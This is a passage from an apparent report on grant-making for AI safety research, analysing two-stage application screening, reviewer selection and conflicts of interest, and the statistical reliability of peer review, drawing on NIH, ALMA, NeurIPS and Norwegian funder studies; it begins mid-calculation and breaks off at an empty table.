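800 × 10 + 101 × 116 ≈ 19,700 hours

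That is a saving of nearly 80%. Even if the short form took 40 hours, the total would fall by more than half.

This comparison somewhat overstates the time saved by the short form, because an easy first step attracts people who would never have written a full proposal. With the 10-hour guess, the two-stage process saves time if at least 170 people would have applied to a one-stage process. The Alignment Project would very likely have had more applicants than that. These figures exclude reviewers' and sponsors' time, and the proposals AISI wanted may have been quicker to write than those for the National Science Foundation.

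Good projects can look weak in a short text, and the number a funder loses this way depends on how closely the first-stage scores match the scores reviewers would give the full proposals. We can roughly estimate the loss with a simple model in which both sets of scores follow a bell curve, AISI shortlists the top 101 of 800, and full review of every proposal would have picked out a best 60.

| Correlation between short-form scores and full review | How many of the best 60 reach the shortlist |
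|---|---|
| 0 (pure chance) | About 8 |
| 0.5 | About 25 |
| 0.8 | About 42 |

Even with a correlation of 0.8, which would be very good, the first stage would lose nearly a third of the best proposals. The panel could not recover them, however careful it was. A longer shortlist would lose fewer, but more applicants would write full proposals that end in rejection. Full review is always correct in the model but makes mistakes in practice, so these figures measure disagreement between the two stages, not lost scientific value.

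Nobody knows the real correlation for AI safety proposals, but some signs suggest that first impressions can be wrong. The ten proposals that Amodei apparently rescued in 2015 won grants nearly as often as the other finalists. The manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund compared first impressions with a language model's assessments and, after a second look, changed about 4% of the verdicts from not promising to promising and about 9% the other way.

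The same fund made eight awards, worth $132,000 in total, and *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* (2026) describes how feedback improved several of the winning proposals. Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu, who proposed to define corrigibility mathematically, first sent an application that the manager considered fairly marginal. The manager encouraged them to engage more with the concept and found their revised proposal very promising. Jared Glover and Alfaxad Eyembe also improved their projects after discussing them with the manager. If the fund had rejected first drafts without comment, it would probably have lost at least one of these projects. The manager was one person choosing among about 100 applications. A funder with 800 could not give everyone the same attention, but it could still send one or two sentences of feedback to applicants who came close.

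Short forms may also favour people whom reviewers already know, because reviewers who have little text to go on look at the applicant's record. The corrigibility fund's manager often found the record more informative than the application, and worried that relying on it gives well-known people too much of the money. AISI asked for five past outputs and told career changers that approval was less likely without evidence of having delivered relevant work. It had also invited people who were just beginning to explore alignment. That invitation is compatible with asking for evidence if the applicant is an established mathematician who is new to AI, but less so if the applicant has no research record.

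A funder could measure these losses directly by inviting a small random sample of the applicants it was about to reject to submit full proposals, without telling the panel which proposals were theirs. If the panel funded these proposals nearly as often as the rest, the screening would be adding little. The applicants in the sample would spend time on proposals that might not be funded, so the funder should probably pay them for it.

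### Using criteria to detect relabelled work

Open Philanthropy had worried about relabelled work after the 2015 competition, and its 2025 call was better protected against it. The guide to the call's 21 areas set eligibility criteria for the content of the experiments (Open Philanthropy, 2025).

Much existing research looks for "jailbreaks", inputs that get a language model to break its developer's rules. Open Philanthropy wanted proposals in this area to focus on cases where the model competently pursues a forbidden goal rather than merely makes mistakes, because it expected mistakes to become rarer as models improved. A team that usually tests whether a model will answer one forbidden question would have to design a different experiment.

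The criterion for "unlearning", or removing dangerous knowledge from a model, was stricter still. It required testing whether attackers with full access to the model and some of the removed facts could recover the others. According to Open Philanthropy, existing methods fail this test completely. A team that had been removing data for some other purpose, such as privacy, couldn't meet the criterion by rewriting the introduction to its proposal. But such exact rules also exclude good ideas that the funder did not foresee.

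A broad call can't rely on rules like these, so it needs questions that work in any field, such as what the team would do without the grant. AISI came close to asking this in its Challenge Fund, which sought research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The Alignment Project had no such criterion, but AISI expected applicants to explain in the 200-word budget statement why they needed its money.

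Without a new grant, the software verification researcher in the earlier example, who now proposes to verify AI systems, might continue the same project more slowly under an existing grant. In that case, the new money mainly speeds up the work. If the researcher would instead go back to verifying aircraft software, the grant changes what they work on. Applicants have an incentive to claim the second, so a funder should check that claim against their other grants and recent papers.

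Another useful question is which result would change the plan. A researcher trying to make AI safer should be able to name a finding that would show the approach doesn't help, and say what they would do next. The verification researcher might say that the method is not worth pursuing if it works only on models a thousand times smaller than those in use. Someone who mainly wants to continue an old project will more often name a technical obstacle unrelated to safety. The question is less useful for early theoretical work, where an honest applicant may not yet know what would count as failure.

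Reviewers can also check whether applicants were interested in the subject before funding was available. The corrigibility fund's manager preferred outsiders who had shown an interest before the fund existed, and wanted evidence from applicants who claimed to have thought about the subject for a long time. Evidence of earlier interest is harder to fake than a statement of motivation, but favoring applicants who have it works against researchers who first learned of the problem from the call. The Alignment Project was trying to recruit those researchers.

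No AI safety funder appears to have published evidence on how well these checks work. Timing is also a problem, because a 300-word form has little room for such questions and by the second stage the funder has already rejected most applicants. Under AISI's arrangement, the sponsors could have asked these questions during the four weeks of drafting, but a sponsor whose job is to strengthen a proposal may also help the applicant find a convincing answer.

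## Choosing reviewers and handling conflicts of interest

A reviewer who knows a topic well is more likely to notice when an applicant has relabelled old work, but is also more likely to have worked with the applicant, competed with them or built a career on the same approach. Funders therefore have to decide how close to a topic their reviewers should be.

### What close reviewers add

In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), the economist Danielle Li tried to measure both the expertise and the bias of reviewers who were close to an applicant at NIH, the US medical research agency. She linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them. She counted a reviewer as close if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

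Li also needed a measure of quality that covered rejected applications. NIH applicants often apply with nearly finished research and publish it whether or not they get the grant. So she matched each application to papers that the same researcher published soon after the review, before a grant could have affected them, and counted their citations.

Good researchers attract more citations, including from reviewers, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of closeness to reviewers with that of quality. An NIH committee typically has 15 to 30 permanent members, who serve for four years, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. Both groups have similar scientific qualifications, but the permanent members have more influence. To separate closeness from quality, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

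Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees with such members were better at telling strong applications from weak ones. Li estimated that ignoring these ties would remove both the bias and the expertise, and lower the quality of the funded research by 2% to 3%. The published version, Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, meaning roughly that they are at least as large.

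Li's draft includes a model of why a committee might accept some bias. The committee wants to fund a proposal only if its expected quality is higher than *U*, the value of the best other use of the money. A close reviewer also gets a private benefit, *B*, if the proposal wins, and so recommends it whenever

expected quality > *U* − *B*

If *U* is 60 points and *B* is 5, the reviewer recommends anything above 55. The committee funds a few proposals it should have rejected, but it gains from the reviewer's more accurate estimates. If *B* is too large, the committee learns nothing useful from a recommendation, and in the model it stops funding proposals in that reviewer's area.

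It's unclear how well these results apply to AI safety. Citing someone is a much weaker tie than employing them or being their friend, and citations are a poor measure of research meant to prevent disasters. *B* may also be larger in a young field, where a grant for one approach can make that approach more respectable and help everyone who works on it.

Bias can also do harm that Li's estimate leaves out. Love's *When the Experts Are Biased* reports Li's view that a researcher who expects reviewers to be biased against her field may put less effort into her research and her application. Li also worried that a "clubby" field would put off students from outside it, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). This matters for AI safety funders who want to recruit from other disciplines.

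Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues found that evaluators scored proposals near their own expertise more harshly, so a funder can't assume it knows whether a reviewer who works close to a proposal's topic will be more lenient or harsher. In a survey of randomised experiments, revised in 2026, Boudreau describes the causal evidence on peer review as limited.

### Why stepping aside may not be enough

The usual remedy for a reviewer's personal tie to an applicant is for the reviewer to step aside. Wennerås and Wold (1997), in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, found signs that this remedy had failed at the Swedish Medical Research Council. The council had refused to release its reviewers' scores, and Wennerås and Wold obtained them only after a court ruled in 1995 that the scores were public documents.

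That year 62 men and 52 women applied for 20 fellowships, which went to 16 men and four women. Five reviewers scored each applicant from 0 to 4 for competence, relevance and method, and the council multiplied the three scores. Women averaged 5% to 10% lower than men on each criterion, and multiplying the scores widened the gap to about 19% in the final score (13.8 against 17.0).

Wennerås and Wold compared applicants with similar publication records, measured mainly by the number of papers and the prestige of the journals. Men received 0.21 points more for competence than women with equal records. To get the same competence score as the average man, a woman had to be about 2.5 times as productive.

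Applicants with a tie to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher than others of the same sex and productivity, even though the council did not let that member score them. Wennerås and Wold concluded that the other reviewers had given higher scores to applicants with ties to a colleague.

This was a small study of one agency in one year. Only about 14 applicants had a tie to a reviewer, so the size of the bonus is uncertain. The other reviewers may also have known something good about these applicants that didn't show in their publication lists. Still, if Wennerås and Wold are right, a panel member who leaves the room can still affect the result, because the remaining colleagues know whose associate they are judging. For strong ties, it would be safer to have a different group judge the proposal.

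### Four ways to organise reviewers

Funders can limit the influence of any one reviewer by changing how many people take part and how they work together.

| Design | Example | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing panel | NIH committees | Members learn to apply the same standards | The same people influence a field for years |
| External reviewers, then a panel | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Wide expertise, with discussion at the end | Many people to recruit and check for conflicts |
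| A few evaluators | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Fast, and open to unusual judgements | Depends heavily on who is chosen |
| Distributed review | ALMA telescope | Small workload for each reviewer | Reviewers judge their competitors |

**Standing panels.** A typical NIH committee meets three times a year and reviews 40 to 80 applications each time. According to Li, applicants usually know who most of the permanent members are and get the committee they ask for. They can therefore look for a sympathetic committee, although usually only one or two cover their subject. Standing panels suit a funder with a steady flow of similar proposals. Most AI safety funders run occasional calls on changing topics, so permanent members would often have the wrong skills.

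The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used both external reviewers and an expert panel to assess applications for its Systemic AI Safety Grants, a programme of seed grants of up to £200,000 for protecting the infrastructure and institutions that use AI. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, two British public funding bodies ran the assessment. More than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. The panel then assessed these for merit and potential impact, and AISI chose 20.

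The winning projects ranged from the use of AI in judicial decisions to the safety of AI agents in telecoms networks, and no small panel could have known all these subjects well. The large pool also kept the workload low. If two people read each application, each reviewer would have had about four to read. But the organisers had to find 150 suitable people and check their ties to applicants. AISI named the panel's chair, Siân John of the security company NCC Group, but did not name the other members or describe any conflict rules in its announcement.

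The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term future, has relied on a small group of "recommenders". In one round they directed $9.6 million, and only three of them made their names public. All the recommenders declared their conflicts at the start, and the group voted on each one. A member with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not direct money to that applicant.

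Anonymity protects reviewers from pressure and resentment, which may be a serious concern in a field where they will meet the applicants again. But it also prevents outsiders from spotting undeclared conflicts of interest. The Swedish case suggests that funders may overestimate the risks of openness. According to Wennerås and Wold, reviewers did not leave the committees in large numbers after the court ruling made scores public. A funder could compromise by publishing the names of all its reviewers after the awards, without revealing who judged which proposal.

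### Distributed review and the ALMA telescope

In distributed review, applicants review each other's proposals. The largest test is at ALMA, an observatory in Chile where astronomers compete for observing time. By 2019 it needed 158 panel members, each reading about 100 proposals. Since 2021 each team has had to nominate a reviewer, who ranks ten proposals from other teams without meeting the other reviewers.

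*Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compared the two systems using more than 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews. One measure was how often two reviewers who had read the same two proposals ranked them in the same order. Random rankings would agree 50% of the time.

| Type of review | Agreement on the order of two proposals |
|---|---|
| Distributed review | 56% to 57% |
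| Panel, before discussion | 56% to 57% |
| Panel, after discussion | 63% to 71% |

Distributed reviewers therefore agreed about as often as panel members did before discussion, which was only slightly more often than chance. About 26% of the proposals in distributed review received both the best and the worst possible rank. Discussion increased agreement but did not necessarily make the rankings more accurate, since panel members may have followed a persuasive colleague. Carpenter and Corvillón did not examine whether either system chose better science.

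They also asked reviewers to rate each other's written comments. The reviewers rated 54% as high quality, 36% as adequate and 10% as low quality, and rated students' comments about as highly as those of senior researchers. Since each team receives ten reviews, it has about a 65% chance of getting at least one low-quality review (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

An applicant who reviews competitors has a reason to mark down the strong ones. Several features of ALMA's system should limit this:

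- Reviewers do not see the names of the teams, and the teams do not learn who reviewed them.
- An algorithm assigns the proposals, so reviewers cannot pick their rivals.
- Reviewers must rank their ten proposals from best to worst, so pushing one down moves another up.
- Ten people rank each proposal. A reviewer who moves a rival from first to last changes its average rank by only 0.9 places.
- Each reviewer sees ten of about 1,600 proposals, so hurting one of them barely improves the reviewer's own chances.

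ALMA also rejects a team's proposal if its reviewer does not submit the required reviews. This rule encourages participation but doesn't ensure that reviews are careful or fair. Carpenter and Corvillón's data on rankings can't show how often reviewers mark down rivals' proposals, so it's uncertain how well these features work.

The protection would be weaker in an AI safety competition. If AISI had used distributed review for the 101 proposals on the Alignment Project's shortlist, each reviewer would have ranked about a tenth of the competition. Reviewers in a small field could also often guess who wrote a proposal. Hiding names makes it hard to judge whether a team can do the work, although it may reduce insiders' advantage. The most experienced applicants to ALMA lost much of their advantage in the years of distributed review, and Carpenter and Corvillón attribute this mainly to hiding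 names.

Distributed review would probably work better for sorting short first applications, where a funder may have hundreds of applicants and too few reviewers. But many applicants to an AI safety call are new to the subject, whereas at ALMA even the students came from teams proposing astronomical research.

### Conflicts in a small field

Strict conflict rules can quickly shrink the pool of reviewers. Suppose 100 people are qualified to judge a proposal, including its three applicants. Each applicant has recently worked with 15 of the others, and no one has worked with more than one applicant. Excluding the applicants and their colleagues removes 48 people. If 30 of the remaining 52 have applied to the same call and are also excluded, only 22 are left, and some of them may not have time to review.

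Some of those 22 will be rivals of the applicants or sceptical of their whole approach, so excluding the applicants' friends can tilt the review against a proposal. In AI safety, people disagree about basic questions such as whether experiments on today's models can reveal much about far more capable ones. A reviewer with a firm view on that question may judge a whole class of proposals by that view, even if they have never met the applicants.

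Ties between reviewers and funders also matter. In 2015, Amodei advised Open Philanthropy and served on the review panel, which added scarce expertise but gave him influence with both the funder and the panel.

Li's results support treating intellectual closeness differently from personal and financial ties. Excluding everyone who works on the same problem would lose knowledge that probably improves the choice of proposals. Excluding an applicant's employer or current collaborator is easier to justify, because a written reference can supply many of the facts that person knows.

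### AI developers as co-funders

AI companies also help fund public research programmes. The Alignment Project's original funders included Anthropic, which develops AI models, and Amazon Web Services, which sells computing power, alongside government bodies and philanthropies. OpenAI joined later. The AI Security Institute told applicants in its guidance that each funder could review and score full proposals by its own criteria.

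There are good reasons to involve these companies. OpenAI's contribution helped the fund grow, and Amazon Web Services offered computing power for experiments that most academics could not otherwise run. Companies' staff also know things that outside reviewers may not, such as whether a proposed safety test would be too slow to use on a large model or whether the company has already tried it. That knowledge would help a panel estimate a project's chance of success and the chance that someone would do the work without a grant.

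But a developer may gain or lose from the research it is scoring. It might prefer a project that makes its own models easier to control over one that could expose a flaw in them. It might also favour research that it would otherwise have to pay for itself, so that public money covers part of the cost. Companies could also apply to the Alignment Project, so a co-funder might have read a potential competitor's plans. Even if the developer behaves properly, applicants who expect it to read their proposals may avoid topics that would embarrass it.

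How much this matters depends on how the company's score is used. If the score only guides the company's own contribution, a critical project can still win money from the other funders. If it counts towards a shared score, the company can help block the project altogether. AISI did not say in the guidance which applied, or publish the other funders' criteria.

AISI's rules on sponsors and conflicts of interest address part of the problem, as does OpenAI's assurance that it would not influence the choice of projects. But the guidance had no specific rule for a company that scores research on its own models.

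A public funder could keep most of the benefit by asking companies for technical advice and leaving the scoring to others. A company's engineers could comment in writing on whether a method is practical and how much computing it needs. The panel would know where the comments came from, and the applicants could reply. Some companies might give less money on these terms, and the funder would have to decide whether limiting their influence was worth the lost money.

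### A panel for a mixed call

Suppose a public funder has shortlisted 40 proposals: 22 in machine learning, six in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and 12 in law, policy and economics. It could use external reviewers followed by a panel of nine:

| Members | Expertise |
|---|---|
| 1 (chair) | Running peer review, with no stake in the results |
| 3 | Machine learning: one each for training models, testing them and keeping them secure |
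| 1 | Mathematics or theoretical computer science |
| 1 | Economics |
| 1 | Law |
| 1 | Public policy on AI |
| 1 | Statistics and research methods |

At least three of the nine panel members should come from outside AI safety, so that the panel does not consist entirely of people who know each other. The funder should also choose a substitute for each subject that only one member covers, because a conflict of interest could otherwise leave the panel without a lawyer when it discusses a legal proposal.

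With three external reviews for each proposal, the funder needs 120 reviews, so 40 people could write three each. If two of the eight panel members other than the chair present each proposal, each member has ten to prepare, far fewer than the 100 or so that ALMA's panel members had to read.

Reviewers should declare their ties after seeing the applicants' names and before reading the proposals. A programme officer should then apply the same rules to everyone:

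| Reviewer's tie | What the reviewer may do |
|---|---|
| Has cited the applicant or works on the same problem | Score, alongside someone from further away |
| Has publicly criticised the approach | Score, alongside someone who has not |
| Close friend, relative, current colleague or recent co-author of the applicant | Nothing on that proposal |
| Works for a company that the results could help or harm | Give written technical advice, but no score |
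| Has applied to the same call | No scoring and no seat on the panel |

If a panel member has a close personal tie to an applicant, leaving the room may not be enough, given the Swedish findings. The funder can send that proposal to two or three additional external reviewers who don't know the panel member, and ask the panel to explain in writing any large difference between its score and theirs. This takes more time, so it makes sense to choose panel members with few such ties.

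The best-qualified reviewer may also be an applicant. Before the call opens, the funder should ask likely panel members whether they plan to apply, and offer to pay those who agree to review instead. If the best-qualified person still applies, the funder can look for someone abroad or in a neighbouring field and accept a less expert review. It can also ask the applicant specific factual questions, such as whether anyone has already tried a method, without showing them a rival's proposal or asking for a score.

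If many of the best reviewers have applied for funding themselves, the funder could divide the proposals into two groups with separate budgets and have the applicants in each group review the other group's proposals. Reviewers then couldn't free up money for their own proposals by marking down the ones they review. They could still be reviewing friends or rivals, so the rules on personal ties would still have to apply. The funder would also have to set the two budgets before it knew which group had the better proposals.

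## How far reviewers agree, and how many are needed

The number of reviewers a funder needs for each proposal depends on how far reviewers agree. One would be enough if any two experts gave a proposal nearly the same score, but studies of grant review have repeatedly found large disagreements. Researchers dispute whether this makes funding decisions arbitrary. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and general science, with some from machine-learning conferences.

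### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals and not from differences between reviewers or chance. Suppose four proposals each get scores from three different reviewers, on a scale from 1 (best) to 9:

| Proposal | Scores | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 7, 3, 5 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 5, 5, 8 | 6 | 3 |
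| D | 4, 8, 6 | 6 | 4 |

Variance measures how spread out the scores are. It is the sum of each score's squared distance from the mean, divided by one less than the number of scores.

The most common measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ² is the variance among scores for the same proposal, and τ² is the variance among the averages the proposals would get from an unlimited number of reviewers. In the example, σ² is the average of the last column, which is 3. The four means have a variance of 2, but some of that is chance, because means of only three scores would differ even if all the proposals were equally good. Chance contributes σ²/3, or 1, which leaves τ² = 2 − 1 = 1. The ICC is therefore 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. About a quarter of the variation in individual scores reflects differences between the proposals, and the rest is disagreement among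 reviewers.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among reviewers with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average squared difference between two scores for the same proposal, and *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the table. In the example these are 6 and about 7.6, so alpha is about 0.21. Alpha is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly, 0 when scores for the same proposal differ as much as scores picked at random, and negative when they differ more. Alpha also works when some scores are missing, which is useful because reviewers rarely read every proposal.

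Researchers often call an ICC of 0.75 or more "good". Krippendorff considered an alpha above 0.8 reliable, and one between 0.67 and 0.8 enough only for tentative conclusions. These thresholds are conventions, and some researchers use more lenient ones.

### Why averaging helps

A funder can get a more reliable result by averaging several reviews, because the reviewers' individual quirks partly cancel out. If one review has reliability *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability *R* of the mean of *n* reviews:

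*R* = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0.2, the mean of three reviews has a reliability of 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. Each additional review raises reliability by less than the one before, so reaching 0.8 takes 16 reviews (3.2/4).

The formula assumes that reviewers make independent errors. Reviewers who trained together may make the same mistake, and averaging their scores won't remove it. The shared mistake would count as agreement, so high reliability doesn't show that the scores are right.

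### Re-reviewing the same proposals

In an early and influential experiment, Cole, Cole and Simon had new reviewers judge 150 proposals on which NSF had already decided (*Chance and consensus in peer review*, 1981). The new scores would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions. NSF had funded about half of the sample, so tossing a coin would have reversed about half. The reviewers therefore did much better than chance, but whether a proposal was funded still often depended on who happened to review it.

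Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, used many more reviews per proposal, about 26. They asked 412 scientists to score three proposals each from a set of 48 submitted for R01 grants, NIH's main project grants. For the overall score, they estimated that the mean of three reviews had a reliability of only 0.2, and that 12 reviews would be needed to reach 0.5. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single review had a reliability of about 0.08.

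The reviewers agreed most about the lead researcher, perhaps because they could count past papers and grants. They agreed much less about the significance of the research, and reaching 0.5 on that criterion would take at least 17 reviewers. If AI safety reviewers behave the same way, they will agree most about applicants' track records, which newcomers to the field lack, and least about which problems matter.

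Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, found even less agreement. They studied 43 reviewers' assessments of 25 NIH applications and found no agreement in either the scores or the written critiques. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score, so two reviewers could list similar weaknesses and still give quite different scores. Pier told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that each reviewer was nevertheless very self-consistent.

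### What explains disagreement at four funders

In the largest of these studies, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications from four Norwegian funders, dating from 2013 to 2024. After removing incomplete records and applications with fewer than two comparable reviews, they analysed 89,284 reviews by 3,974 people. They had published their plan and predictions in *Factors associated with inter-rater agreement in grant peer review* (2025) before running the analysis, which made it harder to pick out only the results they liked.

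The main measure was the distance between a reviewer's score and the average score for the same application. If three reviewers give 4, 5 and 6, the distances are 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. The average distance across the data set was 0.57 on a scale from 1 to 7, so reviewers typically did not disagree by much in absolute terms.

The researchers then estimated how much each factor changed this figure, with the others held constant:

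| Factor | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|
| Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject | 15% more |
| Humanities, compared with mathematics and natural sciences | 13% more |
| Applications submitted ten years later | 12% less |
| In-depth reviews, compared with ordinary panel reviews | 6% less |
| All reviewers of the same gender, compared with an even mix | 2% less |
| Wider spread of reviewers' ages (by one standard deviation) | 1% more |
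| Size of the grant requested | No clear effect |
| More young reviewers | No clear effect |

Specialists agreed less than other reviewers did, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. Specialists may notice technical problems on which informed people can reasonably differ, or funders may have sent them the most complex applications. The funders matched reviewers to applications by expertise, not at random, so the data can't show which explanation is right. Across the study's 15 predictions, the researchers found the expected effect in four cases, no clear effect in seven, and the opposite effect in four.

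Reviewers' general strictness or leniency explained very little of the disagreement. Adjusting every score for its reviewer's usual harshness reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for 3.1% of the variation in the amount of disagreement, and differences between applications accounted for 24.1%. Another 55.2% was unexplained, and most of that probably came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications.

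If reviewers mainly differed in how they turn the same weaknesses into numbers, adjusting for harshness should have helped more. The Norwegian data probably deserve more weight on this point than Pier's 2018 study, in which 43 reviewers supplied only 83 ratings, or about two each. With so few ratings per reviewer, it is difficult to tell a harsh reviewer from one who happened to get weak applications.

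Hesselberg and colleagues expected clearer criteria, examples of what each score means, more time per review and more independent reviews to make scores more reliable, but only gradually. They expected less from training reviewers or replacing the harsh ones, and concluded that neither would be enough to make scores much more reliable.

They also estimated the reliability of scores at each funder:

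| Funder | Average distance from the mean | Reliability of one review | Reliability of the average score | Reviews needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Research Council of Norway | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 14 |

The funders used between three and five reviews per application on average. Dam's reviewers agreed most closely but had the lowest reliability, because its applications all received similar scores. The Kavli Trust's reviewers disagreed most, yet their reliability was higher because scores varied more between applications. A funder that looks only at reliability may therefore blame its reviewers for a low figure when the cause is that the proposals are alike.

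The study has some limits. The Research Council supplied 84% of the reviews, so the comparison between subjects mostly describes one agency. The Kavli Trust had only 12 reviewers. At least one author is affiliated with Dam, although its figures are the least favorable in the table.

### Discussion brings a panel together but not two panels

Panels discuss proposals partly to resolve disagreements like these. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, tested the effect by setting up four panels with a total of 42 experienced NIH reviewers. The panels drew on the same pool of 25 cancer research applications. As at NIH, three reviewers in each panel scored an application beforehand, and the panel discussed only the better-scoring half. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

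| Stage | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, final score | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Discussion made members of the same panel agree much more with each other, but different panels agreed less. For one application, the average scores before discussion ranged from 2.0 to 3.7 across the four panels. Three panels then discussed it and gave final scores of 20, 29 and 50 on NIH's scale from 10 (best) to 90, while the fourth ranked it too low to discuss.

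The recordings show how a panel's scores can change during discussion. In one meeting, three reviewers had settled on a 4 for an application. The chair remarked that a 4 was very favorable given the concerns they had raised, and all three changed to a 5. The panel's final score was 50. Another panel, whose reviewers had started from the same average, gave a final score of 30.

Only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel, so the result is uncertain. The average gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring panels rose from 0.7 to 1.3 points on the nine-point scale after discussion, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment in which 30 reviewers were randomly assigned to two panels that judged the same 65 applications. Discussion did not improve reliability there either.

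Discussion may still be useful, for example when one reviewer corrects another's factual error, and neither experiment tested whether the final scores were more accurate. Even so, a funder shouldn't treat a unanimous panel of nine as nine independent opinions, because some members may have followed a confident colleague, as ALMA's panel members may have done. Reviewers should record their scores before the meeting so the funder can see how far apart they started.

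Reviewers seem to agree about as much when they meet remotely as when they meet in person. *Teleconference versus Face-to-Face Scientific Peer Review of Grant Application* compared two years of in-person meetings with two years of teleconferences and found almost the same spread of scores within panels.

### Evidence from machine-learning reviewers

Machine-learning researchers are likely to review many AI safety proposals, and there is better evidence on how they judge papers. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice sent a sample of submissions to two separate committees. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, a preprint by an independent researcher, gives the results:

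| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Accepted papers that the other committee also accepted | 51% | 49% |

In the 2021 experiment, one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The conference accepted only about 23% of papers, so if both committees had chosen at random, each would have accepted only about 23% of the other's choices, and they would have disagreed on about 35% of all papers. The committees therefore chose the same papers about twice as often as they would have by chance.

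In 2021 the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.586. Huang estimates that each paper usually had four reviewers per committee. If so, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.26 for one review, which is within the range at the Norwegian funders. The comparison is rough because committee members may have influenced each other.

Huang also used public scores from another conference, ICLR, to estimate that two committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers there. The estimate showed no clear trend between 2017 and 2025, even though submissions grew about 24-fold. The method somewhat underestimated disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment, so the true figure may be higher.

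All of these reviewers judged finished papers, and they might well agree less about proposals, which leave more to guess.

### A call with 800 applications

Suppose a funder receives 800 short applications, about as many as AISI did, and shortlists 101. Assume that one review has a reliability of 0.2. The table uses the same kind of bell-curve model as the earlier estimate of what short forms miss. The "best 60" are the applications that would rank highest if an unlimited number of reviewers read them all.

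| Reviews per application | Total reviews | Reliability of the mean | How many of the best 60 reach the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 0.20 | About 22 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 0.43 | About 32 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 0.56 | About 38 |
| 16 | 12,800 | 0.80 | About 50 |

Increasing the number of reviews per application from one to three puts about ten more of the best applications on the shortlist and requires 1,600 more reviews. Increasing it from five to 16 adds about 12 of the best applications but requires 8,800 more reviews. If each reviewer read 20 applications, the funder would need 120 reviewers for three reviews per application and 640 for 16. Finding 640 qualified people would be hard in a field as small as AI safety.

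The funder could get more from the same effort by collecting three reviews of every application and then three more of each of the 200 nearest the cut-off line, for a total of 3,000 reviews. Extra reviews of an application that everyone considers hopeless would rarely change the outcome.

An application with scores of 1, 5 and 9 may also deserve another look, even if its average is far from the funding line. Giraudeau, Leyrat and colleagues (2011), in *Peer Review of Grant Applications*, proposed a method based on the intraclass correlation for identifying applications whose scores differ enough for a committee to discuss.

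More reviews are easier to justify for the full proposals, because there are fewer proposals to review and each award is large. Sixteen reviews for each of 101 proposals would make 1,616 reviews. If each review took three hours and reviewers were paid £50 an hour (both guesses), the reviews would cost about £240,000, less than 1% of the £27 million that AISI awarded. Finding enough suitable reviewers would probably be harder than paying them.

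### Does low agreement make decisions arbitrary?

Some researchers think figures like these discredit grant review. Marsh and colleagues, who studied 10,023 ratings at the Australian Research Council, concluded that its decisions depended substantially on chance. They called the failure to reach acceptable agreement the "most basic, broadly supported, and damning criticism" of grant review. Pier and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the result of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

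Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, replied that some of the lowest figures are misleading because of range restriction, the fall in measured reliability when only proposals of similar quality are compared. The four invented proposals at the start of this section show the effect. Their reliability is 0.25, and Proposal A has by far the best average. Without it, the averages are 5, 6 and 6, which vary less than would be expected from chance alone. The estimate of τ² then falls below zero, and researchers would normally record the reliability as zero, even though the reviewers' scores haven't changed.

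Erosheva and colleagues found the same effect in real data. Across 2,076 NIH applications of all qualities, a single review had a reliability of 0.34 and the mean of three reviews had 0.61. When they kept only the best-scoring two-thirds, the estimated reliability fell to zero. They added that the usual statistical methods can give an estimate of zero when each proposal has only two or three reviews, even if the true reliability is higher.

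The studies with the lowest reliability did use restricted samples:

| Study | Proposals | Reliability of one review |
|---|---|---|
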